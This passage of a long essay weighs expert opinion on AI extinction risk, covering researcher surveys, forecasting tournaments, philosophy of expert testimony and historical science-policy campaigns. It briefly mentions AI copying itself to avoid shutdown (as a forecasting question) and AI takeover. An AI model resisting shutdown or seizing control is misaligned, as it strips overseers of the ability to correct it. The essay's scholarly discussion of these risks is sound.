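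Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that extinction first came up on the third page. Grace also points out that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on seeing the subject, and that only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been AI safety researchers.

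Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given the subject "very little" thought (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, compared with 9% for those who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal.

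This shows that committed worriers aren't responsible for the 5%, but not that people who didn't take the survey would have given the same answer. Someone who has thought hard about existential risk and finds it silly might well ignore a survey on the future of AI, and the test can't detect that person's absence. The result also means that the 5% depends partly on answers from people who admit they have hardly considered the question. Field found in a separate sample that many such people know little about AI safety research.

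A short calculation shows how much is at stake. About 15% of the researchers answered, and 58% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share for everyone is:

0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × *x*

This is at least half only if *x* is about 49% or more. The claim that most researchers see at least a 5% chance would therefore fail if the share who see such a chance were only nine or ten percentage points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. A weaker claim is much safer, because even if only 30% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, about a third of all the researchers would still take the possibility seriously.

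The UCL survey has a similar weakness, and there is less evidence to counter it. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer, but they report no comparison with those who didn't. AI Impacts, by contrast, looked up the public details of 589 non-respondents and found that women and highly cited researchers were less likely than average to take part.

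AI Impacts did more overall to reduce and measure bias, so its survey is the better evidence of what researchers think could happen. This doesn't establish which survey asked the more useful question.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The institute repeatedly asks the same people to forecast the effects of AI so it can later check who was right. It uses "expert" broadly. At its launch the panel had 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists, so more than half worked in policy or economics. In the first three rounds these groups gave much the same forecasts.

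The ninth round took place from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within five years. Panellists estimated the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

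| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

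The 2% assumes slow progress and the 10% assumes rapid progress, so an overall forecast would have to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. These weights are invented, and they leave out a moderate scenario that the panel has also considered. In an earlier round, the institute asked panellists to predict how their colleagues would vote in 2030 on which scenario had come closest to reality. On average they expected 23% to choose the rapid one, but this is a forecast of a vote, so it can't be used as the probability of rapid progress.

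People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in that field and in AI safety, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

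They agree that the danger is large but not on what to do about it. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI itself taking over, but they wanted more spent on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

These leaders' answers can't substitute for AI researchers' answers, because few people would attend such a meeting unless they already thought the risk was serious. Kestin and Soares saw the same effect when they asked their Harvard audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question in March 2026. Before the talk, the median answer was already about ten times the AI Impacts median.

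| Population | Question | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors at leading AI venues | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | October 2023 | Median 5% |
| 661 other authors in the same survey | The same outcome, from human inability to control AI | October 2023 | Median 10% |
| 3,718 authors of AI preprints | The one thing that most worries you about AI | June–July 2024 | 3.4% of people named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
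| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | February 2026 | Median 25% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI risk | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar if companies carry on largely unimpeded | March 2026, before the talk | Median 50% |
| LEAP experts | Probability that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | Median 2% |
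| LEAP experts | The same, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Median 10% |

Several of these numbers look comparable but aren't:

- UCL's 3.4% is a share of people, whereas the medians are probabilities. It doesn't mean that researchers think the risk is 3.4%.
- LEAP's catastrophe could kill a billion people and leave humanity in charge, which the AI Impacts questions would not count. Permanent disempowerment that killed nobody would count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP.
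- The question to the 59 leaders didn't mention AI, so their 25% also includes nuclear war, pandemics and anything else.
- The two AI Impacts questions in the table have no deadline, while the leaders and LEAP were looking ahead to 2100.

A person could therefore give different answers to all of these questions without changing their mind. The gap between 5% and 25% is probably too big for wording alone to explain, and much of it must come from who was asked. The difference between AI Impacts' 5% and LEAP's 2% or 10% is much harder to interpret.

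Older surveys also vary. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019, in which AI researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting project that year, participants estimated the probability of extinction alone, from AI, by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

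### What "expert consensus" can mean

How far signatories speak for other researchers depends on what they signed. Their claim to do so is strongest when they say only that the risk is real. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% of those asked said the problem Russell describes, in which machines do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, was very important or among the most important in AI. But about 42% gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

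The evidence on priorities is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety's signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In the closest result from the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. But AI Impacts defined that research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to understand, and it gave reducing bias as an example to half of those asked. Respondents generally didn't think working on Russell's problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

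The signatories of the pause letter did not speak for most of their colleagues on slowing down. Seven months after the letter, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, including only 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

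Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. The question covered only those systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether opinion changed.

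To describe the consensus accurately, a campaigner could say that most AI researchers who answered a large 2023 survey saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Nine in ten respondents put the chance below 25%, so it would be false to say that experts think AI will probably destroy humanity. Tegmark's 2025 claim that experts "want to ban" superintelligence goes further than the results of any of these surveys. Even in the survey that Sandle reports, the majority includes both people who want to stop and people who only want to slow down.

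## How much should an outsider infer from an expert's endorsement?

Most people who hear that Hinton fears human extinction can't check his reasoning about neural networks. They have to decide how far to trust him, and whether to trust him more than LeCun, who knows the same field and disagrees. Philosophers treat this as a problem of testimony, which concerns when it is reasonable to believe something because someone else says so.

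Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. A novice here is someone who has no opinions on the subject, or none they would feel entitled to rely on. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that such a person might use:

1. the arguments each expert gives;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. their credentials, and what other experts think of their competence;
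4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Goldman thought his five tests for choosing between experts could sometimes justify a novice's choice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that such tests won't reliably improve a novice's judgement. All five are hard to apply to AI risk.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which a novice can't assess, from "exoteric" ones, which a novice can. The case for existential risk contains both. A novice has to take Hinton's word that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn. But a novice can reason about whether a less intelligent being could control a more intelligent one for long, and a computer scientist has no obvious advantage on that question.

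A novice who can't assess the experts' premises can still watch how they argue. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections but gets no answers to their own, that is some sign of greater expertise. By this test, LeCun loses credibility for his remark about testosterone, which missed Bostrom's point, but gains it for his argument about training, part of which Hinton accepts. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect only skill at debating. The test also requires seeing the whole exchange, and most people see only a quotation or two in the news.

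Philosophers disagree about what to do after finding an authority. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's view should replace one's own reasons, because if someone is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate. Others reply that authorities overlook things, and that people who replace their own reasons would have no way to notice if they had trusted the wrong authority. Lange, writing about deference to AI systems, sides with the second group and would withhold deference when a comparably reliable authority disagrees. Such authorities do disagree about AI risk, so someone who wanted to replace their own view with an expert's would first have to choose between Hinton and LeCun.

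### Whose subject is it?

A Turing Award is excellent evidence that someone understands neural networks. But whether AI will cause human extinction also depends on matters the award doesn't cover, such as how companies and governments behave and how hard it would be to kill eight billion people.

Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud, and vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his campaign.

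According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser lacks one or both. Hawking is fairly clearly a trespasser on AI. Hinton is a harder case, because AI risk is what Ballantyne calls a "hybridized question", one that needs evidence or skills from more than one field. What killed the dinosaurs is another such question, and answering it takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers.

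| Field | What its experts know best | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How to build and train AI systems | Knowledge of the arguments about AI goals and control, and of how institutions react |
| AI safety research | Those arguments, and experiments on how AI systems misbehave | Outside checks, and colleagues who started out unconvinced |
| Forecasting | How to turn mixed evidence into probabilities | Technical knowledge, and any past cases of human extinction to learn from |

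Safety researchers have the best claim to expertise on extinction risk from AI, but that claim is limited. Goldman distinguishes experts in the weak sense, who know the existing evidence and arguments, from experts in the strong sense, who must also know many true answers. Safety researchers are plainly experts in the weak sense, and many of the machine learning researchers in Field's survey were not, since they didn't know the subject's basic terms. Nobody has yet shown that safety researchers, or anyone else, are experts on extinction in the strong sense.

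Ballantyne considers three defences that experts might offer for judging questions in another field: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that evidence from their own field settles the question, and that their skills carry over. The first two hardly ever work for a question as open as AI risk.

The third idea, that skill in one field carries over to another, is more tempting, and psychologists have studied it for over a century. In one experiment, boys who had learned how light bends in water adapted better than other boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But skills carry over much less well when the new setting is less similar. Brazilian children who did sums easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Ballantyne also notes that people who lack competence in a field often have trouble recognizing that they lack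 it.

Experts asked about a question that extends beyond their field can learn the other field, or stop giving confident answers to the whole question. They can also make a conditional claim. A machine learning researcher might say that *if* companies build agents that set their own sub-goals, people will find them hard to control, and leave it to others to judge whether companies will do so. Working with people from the other fields also helps, provided they test one another's reasoning and don't just sign the same statement.

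Some philosophers are more lenient. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but also need a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith objected to Ballantyne's argument by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a fair question about AI risk, because either safety researchers or machine learning researchers who find the idea silly could dismiss any outside critic as a trespasser if they set those boundaries.

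### When five endorsements are worth one

If five respected scientists endorse the claim that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, how much their agreement should count depends on how each of them came to believe it.

The usual way to update a belief on new evidence is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In an invented example, a listener starts out giving the claim a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, and each scientist is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false.

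If the five reached their views independently, their ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and the odds become 243 to 49, a probability of about 83%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the listener has heard only one opinion, and the odds become 3 to 49, or about 6%.

Goldman proved the general point by asking what a second endorser, Y, adds when the listener has already heard from X. Y's likelihood ratio is:

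P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is false)

A disciple who always agrees with X will endorse X's claim with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the listener learns nothing new from the endorsement. The same holds for a less devoted follower who copies X 40% of the time in either case.

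People who influence one another can still provide extra evidence. Y might hear X's reasons, think of objections X hadn't considered, and endorse the claim only after finding that those objections fail. Y's view then depends partly on X's, but Y could have caught a mistake in X's reasoning. If each of the other four scientists checked the first one's reasoning in this way, each of their ratios might be 1.5 instead of 1 or 3.

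| How the five reached their views | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four repeat the first | 3 | 6% |
| Four check the first one's reasoning | 15.2 | 24% |
| All five work independently | 243 | 83% |

The real endorsers of warnings about AI risk are spread across this range. Bengio is at the independent end, because he drew on both Russell and Hinton but didn't simply adopt their views. Baeza-Yates is at the other end. He signed the pause letter partly because famous people already had, so his signature adds almost no evidence about the danger beyond theirs. Safety researchers who share friends, forums and funders are probably somewhere in between, and an outsider can rarely tell where.

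Sceptics' opinions can also share a source. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent thinkers can outweigh a much larger group of followers, whichever side they are on. An outsider therefore learns little from the number of signatures alone.

The calculation so far ignores the scientists who declined to endorse the claim, none of whom appear on a list of signatories. Suppose a scientist would endorse the claim with 30% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, which gives the same ratio of three. A refusal then has a ratio of 70% ÷ 90%, or about 0.78. About 22 independent refusals would cancel five independent endorsements and bring the listener back to 2%.

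### Who gains and who pays

Goldman illustrates bias among experts with a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

The incentives around AI are harder to judge. An AI company's chief executive who talks about extinction makes the product sound powerful and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford, but the same talk could bring rules that hurt the company. Denying the danger can be just as profitable. Non-profits that work on AI risk need donors to believe in it, and researchers on other problems lose attention if the public believes in it. Goldman adds that a whole research community competing for money may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders, which a novice has little chance of detecting.

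The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do when every expert may be biased, and suspects that we are usually in this situation. One answer is to look at what the expert gave up to make the endorsement. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn people very probably believes the warning, whereas someone who profits from a warning might give it whether or not they believed it, so the listener learns little about their beliefs.

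A sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. In the invented example, the ratio of three applied to scientists who meant what they said. If the listener suspects that one of them is lying, that scientist's ratio is lower, and a resignation can raise it back towards three but no higher. The evidence is weaker when the person gives up less. Hinton was close to retirement when he left Google, so his departure shows less than it would have in mid-career. People who resign are also likely to be the most worried employees, so they are a poor guide to what their former colleagues think.

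An expert who gains from an endorsement can be as well informed as one who loses by it. An outsider who discounts what company heads say because of their interests also discounts the views of people who have seen unreleased systems. Their warnings are most useful when they include something others can check.

### A tournament on the end of the world

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy.

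Superforecasters have records of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but she also reports answers from 88 superforecasters.)

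Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so for those it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
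| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two AI rows compare the superforecasters with about 30 AI experts. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They write that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing the evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, especially when nobody will ever be able to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

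The format may also have been at fault. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants recalled hasty notes from anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply. Other readers questioned the makeup of the expert group. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%, and those who remained may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

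People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it may seem, since the superforecasters' overall advantage came only from predicting one another well. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The institute tried again with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023, using background reading and video calls. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this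 was because politicians and the public had started taking notice after GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Both also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. But the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

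The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so members of each group seem to expect their views to shift partly together.

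An outsider who adopts either group's number therefore also adopts its starting assumption. The choice matters less over a longer period and for a wider range of disasters. When asked about the next thousand years and outcomes that included very low human well-being, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

### Does a good short-range record help?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts answering questions in their own subjects were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual did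 no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. Averaged over this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%.

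The experts were less wrong about AI, but this gives only limited reason to trust them more on extinction. All four questions were about how fast AI would improve, so one mistaken belief about progress could make all four answers wrong. The questions also bear only on the first step of the argument for existential risk. Someone can correctly predict that AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

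A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the superforecasters' error about AI progress matters. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 AI can cheaply replace human labour or transforms the economy just as much. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. Superforecasters who decide AI is moving faster than they thought should therefore become several times more worried, but most of the gap between them and the experts would remain.

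The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views about existential risk. Most participants were about equally accurate on these questions, so the differences in accuracy may have been too small to reveal a pattern. Forecasts made about eight years ahead can be tested in 2030, when more questions will have answers.

Outsiders can't check experts' estimates of AI extinction risk the way they can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the estimates, and if it survives until 2100, that will be almost no evidence for one estimate over another. Someone who gave extinction a 3% chance expected survival with 97% probability, and someone who said 0.38% expected it with 99.62%, so survival would favour the second person by a ratio of only 1.03.

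Short-range accuracy still shows that a person pays attention to evidence and isn't wildly overconfident. A forecaster who had failed at the easier questions would deserve less trust on the hard one. This accuracy gives an outsider a reason to take both groups seriously, but hardly any reason to prefer one of them.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of this risk. In their view, forecasts of rare or unprecedented events in the distant future shouldn't guide policy unless they concern a purely physical system. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Estimates of extinction from AI have no such basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe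 them as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They would prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The tournament supports much of this. Well-informed people exchanged arguments for weeks and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150, so at least one group's estimate is badly wrong.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. Grace defended her survey of AI researchers on similar grounds. A policy to reduce a risk is worth its cost only if:

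probability of the disaster > cost of the policy ÷ (value of what would be lost × share of the risk removed)

A government that rejects the policy is acting as if the probability were below that threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values what would be lost at $1,000 trillion, and the policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $100 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above it, so the government should adopt the policy whichever group it believes. If the policy costs $1 trillion, the threshold is 1%, and the government should adopt it only if it believes the experts.

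Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows how much of the risk a policy would remove, either. They think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and if so, a high probability of disaster is a reason to avoid restrictions. But if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, as they argue, it is hard to be confident about which policies would increase it.

Both sides can agree on cheap measures. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, experts and superforecasters both gave AI a larger share than any other danger. One sceptic in the follow-up wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The estimated probability matters most for expensive policies, such as a long prohibition on superintelligence. A government considering such a policy would have to rely on estimates that nobody has found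 a way to check.

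## How does authority work inside a coalition?

Ministers and voters seldom hear a warning directly from a scientist. Usually, organisers write a statement and recruit signatories, scientists sign it to certify that the problem is real, funders pay for the staff and the website, and public figures talk about it on television to reach audiences that scientists lack.

This division of labour is older than the campaign about AI. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* recounts the early history of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned about these weapons in a 1955 manifesto, Western scientists pushed for international cooperation, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference in 1957.

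One person can do several of these jobs. Tegmark is a professor doing AI research and the president of the organisation that runs the campaigns. Bengio vouches as an expert that the danger is real, and he also advised on the text of the pause letter.

### The coalition of October 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio can speak with authority about the scientific consensus but are no better placed than anyone else to speak about public support. The Future of Life Institute recruited people to speak about both.

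Hinton and Bengio give the statement its technical credibility. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that many contributors to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in 2025, also signed, as did members of Mila, the AI institute he founded. Because these signatories have ties to Bengio, their signatures are weaker independent evidence than the same number from people unconnected to him.

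Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck are right-wing commentators whose audiences may care little what a professor in Montreal thinks. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, brings government experience and makes the cause harder to dismiss as a right-wing project. The clergy can say that building superintelligence is wrong, which scientists can't establish through science. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" in Hardin's press release. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, links the coalition to the Catholic Church.

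A varied list of signatories gives each news outlet somebody its readers know. Prince Harry brings attention, and the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) puts him ahead of Hinton, a Nobel laureate. BetaKit, which writes for Canadians, led with Bengio and Hinton and also mentioned the musician Grimes and a former heritage minister.

Some signatories also rely on one another's authority. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued in the press release that when AI researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen". Russell, an AI researcher, supported his case by saying that the technology's developers see a significant chance of extinction. Beall's and Russell's statements are therefore only partly independent evidence of the danger.

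Such a mixture may dilute the scientists' standing. Cross (2013) argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that an epistemic community's policy goals must come from its expert knowledge, or it loses authority with the officials it wants to persuade. Gordon-Levitt's complaint about advertising plainly didn't come from expert knowledge of extinction, and an unsympathetic official could treat the whole list as ordinary politics.

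But officials can also judge each signatory separately. Prince Harry's signature doesn't change how much Hinton knows about neural networks. Cross also reports that critics of the theory argue experts have influence only as part of a political coalition, and physicists who worked on arms control say something similar. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) argues that major changes in global policy generally take long struggles by coalitions of key players and advocates. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze in the nuclear arms race. The physicists had expertise in detecting underground explosions that the crowd lacked, but they were too few to hold a demonstration of that size.

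A broad list of signatories helps the scientists reach more people, but it doesn't add to the evidence. It becomes misleading when an organiser describes everyone on the list as an expert. Breadth also limits how detailed the statement can be. Bannon and Rice agree on very little else, and at least one of them would probably not have signed a text that said who would enforce the prohibition and with what powers.

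### What makes governments listen

Political scientists have studied when experts persuade governments, mostly in fields such as trade, pollution and arms control. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, argues that leaders who don't understand a problem may not know what is in their own interest, and that a crisis often pushes them to ask people who seem to understand it. An epistemic community can then shape how leaders see the whole issue.

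Haas describes two views of how leaders respond to experts. In one, leaders defer to whoever gives credible technical advice. In the other, they defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted. He also warns that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, draws on Cross to list five conditions under which experts are more persuasive:

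- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has "policy field coherence", meaning respected numbers, a subject that involves more than social systems alone, and goals that fit existing norms.
- The experts get involved early, or at a technical stage.
- They are credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield concluded that AI researchers met all five conditions and would probably go on meeting most of them, but left open whether they would stay united. Their results were already mixed. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and researchers helped put the issue on the United Nations' agenda, but no ban followed. A boycott worked much faster. When 50 researchers refused in 2018 to work with a South Korean university because of its links to an arms company,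 the university soon said it would not work on such weapons.

Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which supported the San Juan conference, and so was assessing the movement from the inside. Belfield's examples were also about weapons, ethics and safety in general, and employee protests. A campaign to stop superintelligence asks for much more, so the older campaigns that its advocates cite as models are a useful check.

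### The physicists and the missile treaty

Rani gives two reasons why American scientists came to think that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, were dangerous. A country facing such a defence could cheaply overwhelm it by building more warheads, so the arms race would get worse. In a crisis, a country with a defence would also be tempted to strike first, because its interceptors would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

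The scientists had to convince people in two capitals. In Washington, some held official posts. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, quotes Jerome Wiesner, a member of the president's science advisory committee, who had concluded that no defence effort could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. The US government adopted the arms control experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating.

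Persuading the Soviet government took longer. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. According to British Pugwash (2025), he later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year. He didn't say so publicly until 1969, a month before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began, so a tally of public endorsements in 1968 would have wrongly counted him as a supporter of missile defences.

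Large conferences were not enough to change minds like his. *Communicators in the Cold War* argues that the scientists needed smaller, more effective ways of working together, such as the US-Soviet study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side from 1962. Von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defended sites, later cut to one.

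Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Millionshchikov and another senior physicist, Lev Artsimovich, with helping to persuade their government. Rani is more cautious because, although Soviet scientists had connections to the leadership, there is hardly any record of what they told it. The leaders also wanted an arms control success and may have decided that missile defences would never work. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had given up on the technology, and would have signed anyway, or that they still had hopes for it and needed the scientists' argument to change course.

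These possibilities closely match Haas's two views of why leaders listen. Under either view, the scientists were urging a course the leaders already had some reason to take.

Several of these accounts come from interested parties. British Pugwash was describing its own movement, and von Hippel had chaired the Federation of American Scientists. Rani relies heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. She chose the case to find out how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best, so it is much weaker evidence of what usually happens.

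### The biologists at Asilomar

The biologists' campaign began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that her instructor was horrified and contacted Berg to say that the experiment might spread a cancer-causing gene among the public. Mertz dropped the experiment.

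Other experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, soon followed. In mid-1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists to voluntarily stop some of them. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California, where they estimated the risk of different experiments, matched safety rules to each, and agreed that research should continue under strict limits. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports that this agreement helped shape the US guidelines of July 1976.

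The biologists moved quickly partly because they wanted to keep control. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Berg also noticed that participants saw the risks of other people's experiments more readily than the risks of their own.

According to Yi, critics object that the meeting treated risk as a technical matter and left out ethical questions and many of the people the technology might affect. This narrowness probably helped the participants agree, because they had to decide only which experiments needed which precautions, not whether anyone should be engineering genes at all.

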